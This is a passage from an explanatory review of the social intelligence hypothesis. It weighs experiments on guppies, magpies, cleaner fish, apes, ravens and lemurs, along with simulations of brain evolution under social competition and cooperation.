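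A second set of guppy lines allows a more specific test. They were bred for a large or small telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which is important for learning and for combining information from the senses. After five generations, the telencephalon was about 10% larger in the large-telencephalon lines than in the small-telencephalon lines. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, put 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm and timed how long five of the eight took to enter the safe arm. Shoals from the large-telencephalon lines took 50 seconds on average, and the others took 75.

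The two kinds of shoal were equally accurate, and about four fish in five chose the safe arm first. They also stayed equally close together and lined up equally well. The shoals that chose faster also swam faster in the maze, so they may not have decided faster. Boussard and colleagues reply that the same shoals had swum at similar speeds in an open arena without a predator. That makes a general difference in swimming ability unlikely, but fish with a larger telencephalon could be more alarmed by predators. Even if they do decide faster, each fish may be assessing the predator for itself and then following its neighbours, without modelling what they will do.

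So far, researchers have reported no reduction in gut tissue or number of offspring in the telencephalon lines. A 10% change in one region adds much less tissue than a 15% change in the whole brain, so any such reduction may be too small to detect. Males bred for a large telencephalon also had a smaller optic tectum, which processes vision, so they may be saving energy there.

In all these experiments, researchers selected on brain size and looked for effects on behaviour. The social hypotheses reverse this order, with selection for success in social life enlarging the brain. Boussard and colleagues cite one experiment in which researchers bred guppies for their tendency to school and found no difference in telencephalon size from control lines. This counts against the idea that any selection for sociability enlarges the telencephalon. But schooling need not involve knowing other individuals,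 so the experiment did not select for managing relationships.

### Raising animals in larger groups

Triki, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Social complexity affects cognitive abilities but not brain structure*, changed guppies' social environment but not their genes. They kept young adult females for six months in groups of three guppies, six guppies, or three guppies with three splash tetras, a species that guppies also meet in the wild. They then tested 80 of the guppies alone.

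In one test, guppies learned which of two colours came with food, and then had to relearn the rule when the colours were switched. Fish from both kinds of larger group relearned it better than fish from groups of three. They did no better at learning the first colour, or at swimming round a transparent barrier to reach food without bumping into it. Neither whole-brain volume nor the volumes of the five main brain regions differed between treatments. Within each treatment, fish with a relatively large telencephalon tended to relearn better, so rearing conditions and brain anatomy seem to have affected the same skill separately.

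If living in larger groups improves learning without enlarging the brain, an animal can adapt to its companions without needing much extra brain capacity. Triki and colleagues suggest that connections between neurons or the activity of genes might have changed instead of brain size. However, their statistical model did not account for fish sharing tanks. The 80 fish came from only 30 tanks, and fish that have lived together for six months may be alike for reasons unrelated to group size, so the evidence is less certain than the reported probabilities suggest.

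The result for mixed groups is also hard to explain in terms of modelling conspecifics. The experiment found no difference in benefit between adding three tetras and adding three more guppies. Guppies may learn to predict tetras too, but they may also benefit just from living somewhere busier. When the researchers watched some of the tanks, they found little difference in aggression or in how closely the fish gathered.

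In other species, social surroundings do change the brain's anatomy. Ashton and colleagues list such effects in fish, mammals, insects and frog tadpoles kept at different densities. Desert locusts also differ in the size of brain regions depending on whether they live alone or in swarms. Tadpoles and locusts do not keep lasting relationships, so a brain that responds to crowding is not necessarily responding to the demands of knowing individuals. Social rearing also does not always produce an overall gain, since sticklebacks reared in groups developed a larger optic tectum but a smaller olfactory bulb than those reared alone.

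Many of these experiments compare animals in groups with animals in isolation. Isolation is stressful for a social species, so a difference may reflect harm to the isolated animals rather than a benefit of having companions to think about. Experiments on cichlid fish avoid total isolation and measure a more relevant skill, social competence, which is the ability to adjust to a social situation. Young cichlids raised with parents and helpers later showed more social competence than those raised without adults. This is evidence that animals learn to deal with one another by living together, although adjusting well need not involve modelling others.

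For primates, Ashton and colleagues cite work by Jérôme Sallet and colleagues on captive rhesus macaques living in groups of different sizes. Macaques with larger social networks had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. A free-ranging monkey with a particular kind of brain might seek out more companions, but people decide which captive monkeys live together, so group size more likely affected the brain. However, the researchers did not follow individual monkeys' brains over time.

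Macaques with larger brain measurements also tended to have higher dominance rank. High rank could improve a monkey's access to food and mates and so increase its offspring, but the study did not count offspring. The link between grey matter and rank also does not show which came first. A monkey might rise in rank because it predicts its rivals well, or its brain might change because high rank alters how others treat it.

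### Magpies and cleaner fish in the wild

The best field evidence connecting group size, cognition and reproduction comes from Australian magpies near Perth, which live in stable territorial groups and help to raise one another's young. Ashton and colleagues tested birds from 14 groups of 3 to 12. The four tasks were to go round a barrier to reach food, learn which colour marked the food, relearn this when the colours switched, and remember which of several wells contained food. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, gives the sample as 56 birds.

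Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so Ashton and colleagues combined the results into a general score. Birds in larger groups scored higher, and differences in body size, food intake, fear of new objects and time spent at the task did not explain this. Ashton and colleagues also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. The link with group size appeared only as the birds grew older, which suggests that experience in the group contributed to it. If clever parents had clever chicks and also attracted larger groups, the link might be expected earlier, though some inherited differences take time to appear.

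Females with higher scores had greater reproductive success. Most studies of social cognition lack this link, but it is a correlation, and Smulders questions whether the common factor behind the four tasks is cognitive. A persistent or highly motivated bird could do well on every task and might also feed its chicks more. Birds in the same group also share a territory, so 56 birds provide only 14 independent observations of group size. A territory with some unmeasured advantage might support both a larger group and better development.

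The tasks are also limited because none requires a magpie to predict what another magpie will do. If birds in large groups become better at all kinds of learning, that supports the version of the social intelligence hypothesis in which social life favours general intelligence, but it does not show that modelling companions improves their scores or their breeding success.

Later studies looked at interactions within groups. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports a link between social interactions and cognition in young birds. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* reviews findings that birds that received aggression more often learned colour associations better, while birds that started fights more often tended to do worse. Frequent victims may benefit from learning which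 calls or postures come before an attack, which would be behaviour reading.

Magpies involved in aggression with more members of their group performed worse, so having more relationships of every kind to manage does not necessarily make a magpie learn better. Magpies may also have little rank order to track, since *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* reports that observers had seen no consistent dominance hierarchy.

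In *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, Ashton, Kennedy and Radford argue that research on social intelligence has neglected rivals from outside the group. An animal that defends a territory may have to judge the strength of neighbouring groups, remember where it met them and decide when to fight. They call skill in such encounters "Napoleonic" intelligence. In magpies, however, cognitive performance was unrelated to how often a bird interacted with other groups or other species. This is evidence against a simple effect of encounter frequency, but a few dangerous encounters could matter more than many routine ones.

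Most of a cleaner fish's partners belong to other species. Cleaners eat parasites from the skin of larger fish, their clients, but can cheat by biting off mucus instead. A bitten client may leave, and it can find another cleaner more easily where cleaners are common. Cleaners there therefore have more to gain from predicting which clients will tolerate cheating. Zegni Triki and colleagues, whom both the guppy rearing study and De Meester cite, found that cleaners living at higher population densities have larger forebrains with more cells.

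The pattern is expected if competition for clients favours a larger forebrain, but density also affects how much food each cleaner gets and how often it meets other cleaners. A correlation across places also does not show whether the difference is inherited or develops during each fish's life. If dealing with clients is the cause, the benefit of predicting others extends to other species, and the size of a cleaner's own social group would be a poor measure of that benefit.

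### Counting costs and benefits in offspring

The guppy selection experiments come closest to measuring both the drawbacks and the benefits of a larger brain. Large-brained fish produced fewer offspring, but *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones. Whether better survival makes up for having fewer offspring depends on the risk of predation.

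Suppose a small-brained female bears *n* young in each clutch and survives to produce another clutch with probability *s*. From her first clutch onward, she can expect *n*/(1 − *s*) young. A large-brained female that bears 10% fewer young per clutch does better only if her risk of dying between clutches is more than 10% lower. Her risk must be below 45% if the small-brained female's is 50%, and below 9% if it is 10%. Where there are no predators, a larger brain cannot lower this risk by helping her avoid them, so it may not reduce deaths enough.

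Her slower early growth may raise the requirement further by delaying her first clutch. Males also inherit the genes for larger brains but gained no detectable survival advantage from them. They might instead benefit by finding females faster or through the more developed sexual traits that went with larger brains. Measuring the net effect would require counting the surviving descendants of both kinds of line in the same surroundings. The published drawbacks and benefits come from separate experiments, so they do not show which are greater.

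Even if large-brained guppies did better overall than small-brained ones, this would not show that the benefit came from modelling companions, since it could have come from avoiding predators. Researchers could test for a social benefit by keeping large-brained and small-brained lines together in ponds with similar food and predators, with companions staying the same in some ponds and changing daily in others. If the benefits of modelling familiar individuals outweigh the drawbacks, large-brained fish should do better relative to small-brained fish in the ponds with stable groups than in the others.

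The magpie data have one advantage over the guppy data because a female's reproductive success already reflects the energy she used for learning and maintaining her brain, so that energy does not need to be subtracted separately. If the ability measured by the test caused her to raise more young, she gained more from it than she lost. But a female in good condition may be able to support both a well-developed brain and a large brood. Test scores and brood size would then rise together even if a slightly less capable brain would have let her raise more young.

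## Behavioural tests of what animals understand about each other

None of the tasks in the magpie study involved predicting another magpie, and most of the evidence on brain size doesn't test whether animals predict each other's behaviour either. If large brains are worth having because they let animals model others, animals must actually model others. Researchers can test this by putting an animal in a situation where it does better if it predicts another's behaviour.

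### What a test has to rule out

Animals can pass many such tests by reading behaviour. Subordinate chimpanzees go for food that a dominant cannot see, but like the monkey with the fig, they may only have learned a rule about faces. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives a typical such rule, that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it.

Researchers can design experiments to exclude particular rules. One suggested rule is that chimpanzees avoid any food a rival has looked at, as though the rival had an evil eye. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Kaminski and colleagues tested this. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three opaque buckets. Both had watched a piece of food go into one bucket, and only the subject had seen food go into another. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's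 sight, the subject avoided the bucket they had both seen filled, which was probably empty by then. When the subject chose first, both pieces were still there and it had no reason to prefer either. If the subject had simply feared food the rival had looked at, it would have avoided that bucket in both cases.

Another rule still fits, which is that rivals take food they have watched someone hide. A critic can nearly always find such a rule once the results are known. Cecilia Heyes therefore proposed a different kind of test, which *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, one transparent and one opaque, then meets other chimpanzees wearing them. It has never seen others wear the goggles before, so it cannot have learned a rule about how wearers behave. If it treats the two kinds of wearer differently, it must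 be using its own experience of what it could see through each pair.

### False beliefs in great apes

The best-known test of theory of mind checks whether a subject expects someone to act on a false belief. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it. Great apes had repeatedly failed non-verbal versions of the test. Then, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) recorded where apes looked while they watched a film.

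Researchers tested 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In the first film, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick, and Kong runs away while he is gone. The man then walks back towards a point midway between the haystacks. The researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first in the next 4.5 seconds. In the second film, Kong steals a stone and hides it under one of two boxes.

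Each film had two versions. In one, the man sees Kong or the stone move to a second hiding place before he leaves. In the other, he leaves after the first hiding and misses the move. An ape that always looked at the last hiding place would be right in the first version and wrong in the second. Kong or the stone was gone by the time the man returned, so the apes' own knowledge gave them no reason to look at either place. Twelve people who saw only the man's approach or reach could not tell which side he would choose.

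| Film | Looked first where the man should search | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong in the haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The same film, repeated with the same apes | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| Stone under the boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 |

Only the third result is clearly better than chance on its own. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 0.10 for the haystack film, 0.28 for the repeat and 0.02 for the boxes. The two haystack tests together are significant (p = 0.039), though they used the same animals.

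The apes' looks in the practice scenes are harder to explain. Before each test, they watched two scenes in which the man saw the hiding and searched in the right place. Those searches should have been easier to predict than one based on a false belief. Yet the apes' first looks split 18 to 15 in the second practice scene with the haystacks, and 15 to 16 in the repeat. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some apes needed the practice scenes to become familiar with the story, but by the repeat the apes had already watched it once.

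The apes could also have used a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, using a version of the goggles experiment. Each of 47 apes first spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier while a person moved objects and food behind it. Some apes had an opaque barrier and others one they could see through from close up, but the two looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which the man hides behind such a barrier while Kong moves the object and takes it away. Only apes whose own barrier had been opaque should expect him to search where he had last seen the object.

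First looks did not differ between the two groups (p = 0.46). The researchers also compared how long each ape looked at the two boxes, using the score

(*T* − *D*)/(*T* + *D*),

where *T* is the time spent looking at the box where a mistaken man would search and *D* is the time spent on the other. Among the 30 apes included in this analysis, scores were higher in the opaque group (p = 0.033). That is the predicted result, but it appears on only one of two measures, and a threshold corrected for using both would be 0.025. Kano and colleagues also note that researchers had found it difficult to replicate the original study of human infants, especially the version in which the person misses the first move.

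Apes also seem to respond to beliefs in tasks that let them act. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, apes could help a person by unlocking one of two boxes. They unlocked the correct box in 76.5% of trials when the person had a false belief about where an object was, and in 53.1% when the belief was true, with 17 apes in each condition. An ape might respond this way by recognising that the person does not know where the object is, without representing his false belief.

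Even in the barrier experiment, an ape could be following a rule. It could have learned that a cloth blocks the path between a face and an object, and expect people to search where that path was last clear. But a rule general enough to apply to a barrier the ape met the day before is close to an understanding of seeing. Using it would also count as modelling others in the broader sense, because the ape would have to keep track of what this particular man could and could not have seen.

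### Ravens at a peephole

Ravens hide food and steal from one another's caches. When a rival is watching, they hide food more quickly and return less often to improve the cache, since touching it reveals its location. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, used this behaviour to test whether ravens would act as if watched when they could not see a watcher.

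The experiment took place in two rooms joined by windows with covers, and each cover had a peephole. The researchers taught ten ravens to look through a peephole at a person hiding cheese next door, and then to go in and find it. One raven was scared of the peepholes and dropped out. In the test, the researchers gave each of the other nine food to hide, with the windows covered and one peephole open. The next room was empty, but a loudspeaker played a raven's calls. The ravens could not see another bird's gaze, and they had never seen another raven use a peephole.

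When the ravens heard calls and the peephole was open, they finished their caches more quickly (p = 0.012) and returned to improve them less often (p = 0.024) than when live ravens were next door and both windows and peepholes were closed. They still went back to look at their caches without touching them, so the calls and the open peephole had not simply frightened them away.

Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens had generalised from their own experience of looking through the hole. The evidence has two weaknesses besides the small number of birds. First, the researchers did not play recorded calls with both peepholes closed, so the trials they compared differed in the source of the calls as well as in whether a peephole was open. Second, they report no significant difference between the peephole trials and trials with open windows, but the p-value for the time taken to finish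 a cache was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05 only because they had corrected for multiple comparisons. The ravens may therefore have treated an open peephole as less of a threat than an open window.

The ravens also did not reliably hide food in the part of the caching room that a watcher at one peephole could not see. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dogs did not pass a similar test of whether they would use their own experience of a barrier to judge what someone else could see.

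### Lemurs and a competitor's gaze

Experiments on apes and ravens can show what abilities a species has, but not whether social life favoured them. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) compared six lemur species whose group sizes are unrelated to their brain sizes. Of the 96 animals, 60 did the social task, 62 did the nonsocial task and 26 did both.

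In the social task, a lemur chose between two plates of food, each with a person behind it. One person could see the food and would remove it if the lemur approached. The other could not see it. Lemurs chose the second person's plate in 67.5% of trials when her back was turned and in 62.1% when her head was turned away from the food. They scored 51.2%, no better than chance, when she wore a headband over her eyes and the other person wore one over her mouth. Lemurs therefore seem to rely on the direction of the body or head, as one would expect of an animal using a learned rule.

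Lemur species that live in larger groups did better on the social task. Species averages ranged from 48% to 75%, and each additional group member was associated with a score 1.65 percentage points higher (one-tailed p = 0.03). The nonsocial task required a lemur to reach around to the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food through the tube's side. On that task, each additional member was associated with an increase of 0.65 points, which was not significant.

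This does not establish that group size matters more for social skill than for nonsocial skill. The standard errors, calculated from the published statistics, are about 0.7 for the social slope and 1.5 for the nonsocial one, so the two slopes could easily be equal. The social result also depends heavily on ring-tailed lemurs, which have the largest groups in the sample and the highest scores. Without them, the relationship remained significant only when the cue was a turned back.

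The result also depends on what counts as a group. MacLean and colleagues used a group size of 5.4 for ruffed lemurs, the lowest scorers. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) lists 24 for the same species, whose groups split and re-form. Replacing 5.4 with 24 changes the slope of an ordinary regression through the six species averages from 1.65 to −0.25. The smaller figure may better reflect how many companions a ruffed lemur deals with at once, but the conclusion should not depend so much on which figure is used.

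Fichtel and colleagues gave three lemur species a battery of tests that other researchers had used on monkeys and apes. Mouse lemurs, which forage alone, did not differ significantly in overall performance from the two group-living species. The lemurs scored lower than monkeys and apes on physical problems but matched them on social ones, although a mouse lemur's brain is 1.6 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's is 368. Some of the social tests may have been too hard to reveal differences between species. For example, no lemur copied a demonstrated solution, and none of the three species reliably followed a person's gaze. In MacLean and colleagues' study, too, neither absolute nor relative brain size predicted performance. If these tasks measure the social skills that matter, those skills require little extra brain tissue.

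### Depth of reasoning in a hiding game

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tried to measure how primates predict an opponent by analysing the order of the primates' choices. Thirty-nine lemurs, monkeys and apes from seven species played a game in which a familiar keeper hid fruit in one hand, and the animal got the fruit if it picked that hand. A computer told the keeper which hand to use, following one of three methods.

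- The biased method chose the same hand 65% of the time, whatever the animal did.
- 0-ToM (zero-level theory of mind) tracked how often the animal had recently chosen each hand, and hid the fruit in the hand it expected the animal to avoid.
- 1-ToM assumed that the animal was itself a 0-ToM player trying to predict the keeper.

Suppose an ape has chosen the left hand in seven of the last ten trials. 0-ToM predicts that it will choose left again and puts the fruit in the right hand. If the fruit has often been on the right lately, 1-ToM predicts that the ape has noticed and will switch to the right, so it puts the fruit in the left. To beat 1-ToM consistently, the ape would have to work out that the keeper expects it to be predicting him, which is 2-ToM reasoning.

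The animals beat the biased method and lost to the other two. Devaine and colleagues then compared each sequence of choices with ten models. Four involved no theory of mind, such as a model that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones. They classed the other six as compatible with theory of mind. The simplest of these was influence learning, in which a player learns how its own choices affect the opponent's next choice, without considering what the opponent believes.

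The estimated probability of playing in one of these six ways ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. It correlated with brain volume (r = 0.75, p = 0.03) but not with group size (r = −0.22). The statistics imply that this p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. A direct comparison of the two predictors gave p = 0.07. In this sample, dividing the species by brain size also separates apes from monkeys and lemurs, so any other difference between apes and the rest could explain the pattern.

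The researchers found no strong evidence that any of the animals reasoned about an opponent's beliefs, so neither brain size nor group size predicted depth of reasoning in the strict sense. Influence learning fitted apes best, with an estimated frequency of 50%. Monkeys and lemurs mostly seemed to learn by trial and error. The result counts against a simple link between group size and influence learning, but a sample of seven species is too small to rule out a moderate one.

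Species with larger brains won less often. The apes played as though the keeper were cooperating with them, perhaps because the same person fed them every day. They tended to repeat their choices, which would help a friendly partner coordinate but makes those choices easier for an opponent to avoid. A more elaborate way of predicting others can therefore do worse than a simple one if it starts from a mistaken idea of what they want.

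### The cost of another level for humans

Humans do beat both 0-ToM and 1-ToM at this game. In an earlier experiment, the same research group estimated that 59% of adults played as 2-ToM and 26% as 1-ToM. Each level requires more computation than the one below. A 1-ToM player estimates how fast its opponent learns and how consistently the opponent acts on what it has learned. A 2-ToM player does this for an opponent that is making the same estimates about the player. None of the opponents in the experiment went deeper than 1-ToM, so a third level would not have helped. The frequencies therefore don't show that people stop at 2-ToM because a third level is too demanding.

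Brain scans show more directly that attributing mental states requires extra activity. *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* reviews studies in which people watched two animated triangles. When one triangle seemed to coax or mock the other, regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, and where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, were more active than when the triangles drifted at random. These studies compare thinking about mental states with not doing so, and do not measure how much activity a second or third level of nested reasoning adds. If nested reasoning uses as little extra energy as harder visual tasks seem to, the main demands of another level may be time, errors and the capacity to do it at all.

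### Simple rules and running feelings

Louise Barrett, Peter Henzi and Drew Rendall have argued that animals can live in complex societies by following simple rules. A monkey that grooms its usual partners, gives way to whoever has beaten it before and stays near its relatives can take part in an elaborate network without any picture of the whole. Devaine and colleagues agree that rigid hierarchies and simple heuristics are enough to meet most social challenges in most primate species. In their own models, one such shortcut, a fixed weighted sum of both players' recent moves, reproduces about 80% of the choices that theory-of-mind players make.

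Cooperation may need more than this if an animal has to keep track of the favours it exchanges. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, distinguish four ways of returning help that differ in how much an animal has to process.

| Way of returning help | What the animal uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | An automatic response to receiving help | Plants and the fungi on their roots |
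| Attitudinal | Whether the last encounter was good or bad | Norway rats |
| Emotion-based | A feeling built up over many encounters | Vampire bats |
| Calculated | Amounts given and received | Adult humans, in some dealings |

The emotion-based form is also called emotional bookkeeping. Suppose a monkey has a feeling *F* towards each companion, between 0 and 1, and updates it after each encounter:

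*F*(new) = *F*(old) + *k*[*x* − *F*(old)],

where *x* is 1 if the companion helped and 0 if it refused. With *k* = 0.1, one refusal lowers a feeling of 0.8 to 0.72, and ten in a row lower it to 0.28. The monkey stores one number for each companion, however many favours they have exchanged. With *k* = 1, only the last encounter counts, which is attitudinal reciprocity.

If help depends on a slowly changing feeling, it should balance out over months but not from one hour to the next. *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* (Berra, 2014) collects evidence of this pattern. Japanese macaques mostly groom and support those that groom and support them, but in a year of observation relatives never supported each other immediately after grooming. Ravens and chimpanzees also balance their favours over long periods. Across 22 primate species, females give the most grooming to those that groom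 them most, even after researchers account for kinship. The vervets at the food boxes, which did not seem to expect anything in return for recent grooming, also fit this pattern.

This evidence does not show that a feeling links the favours, because two monkeys that spend a lot of time together have more chances to help each other, which could produce a long-term balance without any record. But the lack of short-term exchange counts against detailed calculation. Schweinfurth and Call reach a similar conclusion about rats from experiments in which one rat pulls food within reach of another. Rats give more to partners that helped them, even after delays of up to six days, but they do not match the amount they received and seem to rely on the last encounter.

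Emotional bookkeeping still requires an animal to recognise its companions and remember something about each. A feeling about a partner reflects that partner's habits, so an animal that used the feeling to predict help would be modelling others in the broad sense. But emotional bookkeeping does not require the animal to represent beliefs or reason about what a partner expects. If most cooperation works this way, exchanging favours gives animals a reason to have good social memory, but little reason to have theory of mind.

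### New partners and new situations

The usual reply is that rules and feelings work only where the animal has relevant experience. An animal that understands what others see or want can cope with an unfamiliar partner or situation. Game theorists have proved a theorem on the value of such knowledge in new situations.

The evidence on new partners only partly supports this reply. Female rats that have received help from one rat become more helpful to others, including rats they have never met. This rule for dealing with strangers takes little thought, but it leaves the rats open to cheats. They give over 20% more food to a partner they have already dealt with, so their behaviour becomes more selective as they gain experience. Berra describes children of five and six who preferred to help classmates they had seen helping others, although they could not state a moral principle behind this preference.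 A good feeling about the helpful classmate could be enough to explain it.

Rules learned from past behaviour do seem to fail in new situations, and many animals fail in them too. Lemurs could use a turned back as a cue, but not a headband over the eyes. Apes competing against a familiar keeper in an unfamiliar contest kept treating him as a friend, and lost. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through visor over one in an opaque visor, although they had experience of both. But Kano and colleagues report that when chimpanzees competed for food, they chose to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than one they knew a rival could see through. Together with the ravens' response to the peephole, this is the best evidence that some animals can go beyond rules about behaviour they have already seen.

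How much animals gain by modelling others depends on how often they would go wrong by following a rule instead. In the earlier game, a monkey that helps a cheat loses 1 unit on the first meeting and can refuse afterwards. If she meets five cheats in her life, recognising them in advance would save her at most 5 units. The saving would be smaller in a stable group with few newcomers, even if the group were large.

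## Simulations of brain expansion under social competition

Simulations let researchers vary conditions they cannot change in primate evolution, such as the number of cheats or the energy a brain uses. Researchers set the benefits and drawbacks of greater mental ability, then observe whether it spreads through the simulated population. The results can show that an argument such as Humphrey's ratchet works, but only under those assumptions.

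### Learned tactics and contests for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates populations of roughly 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates. Occasionally a male invents a tactic that helps him win contests, and other males can learn it from him. Two inherited traits affect how well a male learns. Learning ability, *a*, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how quickly he picks up a tactic. Capacity, *c*, is roughly the number of tactics he can hold, up to a set ceiling of 16, 32 or 64. Everyone starts with both traits at zero.

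Four processes then run side by side:

1. Females give birth, and each child inherits a mixture of its parents' genes, with occasional mutations.
2. The child survives to adulthood with a probability that falls as *a* and *c* rise.
3. Males invent, learn and forget tactics. A tactic spreads faster if it is simple and if many males already know it.
4. Each male's tactics add up to a score. The male with the higher score usually wins a contest, and males that win more contests father more young.

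Suppose one male knows a tactic of average value and the others know none. He wins 56% of his contests instead of 50%, according to the model's formulas. How many more mates he gets depends on how many a male would have if he won every contest. If that maximum is 20, he gets 66% more mates than an average male. If it is 10, he gets 48% more, and if it is 5, 31% more.

Once every male knows the tactic, the average male has no more mates than before, because the number of females has not changed. The competitive version of the hypothesis allows for this.

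The chance that a child survives to adulthood is

*v* = exp{−½[(*a*/2)² + (*c*/2*c*max)²]},

where *c*max is the ceiling on capacity. A child with full capacity and no learning ability has a 12% chance of dying, and one with the maximum of both has a 22% chance. Daughters run the same risk as sons, although only males use the tactics.

### A long wait, an explosion and a limit

For thousands of generations almost nothing happens. A male needs learning ability to acquire others' tactics and capacity to keep them, so either trait alone only lowers survival. This dormant phase ends when one trait happens to persist until a mutation adds the other, and males with both live long enough to learn something useful. With settings that Gavrilets and Vose consider realistic, the phase lasted 5,000 to 25,000 generations, or 115,000 to 575,000 years at 23 years a generation.

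The length of the wait depends mostly on the supply of mutations, so it reflects the assumed genetics more than social life. In a population of 100, with 16 genes for each trait, two copies of each gene and one mutation per 100,000 copies, a mutation affecting capacity appears about once in 31 generations, and most of these mutations soon disappear by chance. Larger populations and more genes per trait shortened the wait the most.

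In the explosive phase, each new tactic makes capacity more useful, and greater capacity keeps more tactics in circulation. Learning ability and capacity both reach substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Capacity rises further because it acts almost as a fixed limit. A male whose memory is four-fifths full still learns at about 90% of full speed, but the rate drops to 37% when his memory is full and almost to zero beyond that. Low learning ability only delays him, because he gets many chances to learn a tactic that most other males know.

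The population enters the saturated phase when the reduction in survival from extra capacity balances the gain in matings. Each extra unit of capacity reduces survival slightly when capacity is small and by more as capacity grows. With the ceiling at 64, average capacity was 57.0 when a male who won every contest had 20 mates, 54.5 when he had 10, and 47.5 when he had 5. With fewer mates to gain, each extra tactic is less valuable, so the balance comes at a lower capacity. Average capacity fell by only 17% when the maximum number of mates fell by three quarters, partly because few males come close to winning every contest. For the male with one tactic in the example above, the gain in matings fell by about half.

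Gavrilets and Vose suggest that cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings as many additional children. They warn against applying the model directly to human history, and the modest drop in capacity only weakly supports their suggestion.

The males in this model do not predict what others will do. A tactic adds the same amount to a male's score against any opponent. The results therefore support the idea of an arms race in learned skills, but they do not show that modelling others would start one.

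### Networks that pay for each neuron

*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) simulated individuals that respond to particular partners. Each of 50 individuals has a small artificial neural network that receives both players' payoffs from the last round and produces a probability of cooperating in the next. A network can have up to ten processing neurons, each of which can have a memory neuron that stores its previous state. A network with neither kind repeats its first move. Everyone plays everyone else repeatedly, and an individual's fitness is its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its neurons. The researchers ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each of two games.

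| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation should disappear. In the snowdrift game, partners share the benefit of any work that either does, so a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating than by also doing nothing. Among 50 players, cooperating and defecting earn the same when an average of 11.5 players (23%) cooperate.

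McNally and colleagues measured selection for larger networks as the covariance between fitness and number of neurons in each generation. Fitness already includes the penalty for neurons, so a positive covariance means that individuals with more neurons did better despite it. Selection was strongest when cooperation was rising from zero in the prisoner's dilemma and when it was just above 23% in the snowdrift game.

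Partners sometimes differ enough that the neurons needed to tell them apart are worth having. A conditional cooperator can then get a payoff of 6 a round with other cooperators while limiting its losses to defectors. Once conditional cooperators are common, however, unconditional cooperators spread among them because they need fewer neurons, and defectors then spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. Larger networks are therefore favoured only some of the time.

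Populations with larger networks cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of −0.23), although their cooperation peaked at higher levels. The neurons that let a network recognise a cooperator also let it exploit one. Some networks cooperated at first and then defected, and others responded to one defection with two. Conditional networks may also have made more mistakes, because the design makes it hard for a network to switch between moves and still choose each with near certainty. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was 0.009, which is statistically significant because of the large number of simulated generations but too small to matter.

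McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more individuals played like the copying partner in the first section, or repeated their last move if it had scored well. In the prisoner's dilemma, this held only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was less common, more exploitative conditional strategies were associated with stronger selection.

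These networks do not need to represent beliefs. A memory neuron keeps one running value instead of a list of past moves, and McNally and colleagues compare it to an emotional state. It resembles the feeling an animal may build up towards a companion over many encounters.

### When relatives need no conditions

McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because unconditional cooperation can then take over the population. They did not simulate this, but the argument follows from their payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 5, whatever the partner does. By the calculation used earlier for mole-rat helpers, the gain from cooperating is 5*r* − 1, where *r* is relatedness. This is positive when *r* is above 1/5, so in any one round it is better to help even a half-sibling that always defects,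 and neurons used to predict its move bring no benefit.

In the earlier example, where help gave the partner 3 units, the threshold was 1/3, and a half-sibling's relatedness fell below it. The relatedness that makes prediction unnecessary therefore depends on how valuable the help is.

### Selfish skills and group-serving skills

Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, compared two kinds of learned skill. Tricks get an individual a larger share of its group's food. Hunting skills get the group a larger share of the food in the environment, which all its members then divide. Both take up memory, and each unit of memory adds one unit to brain volume. Parents have to give a child two units of food per unit of brain volume, so a child with the starting volume of 20 needs 40 units.

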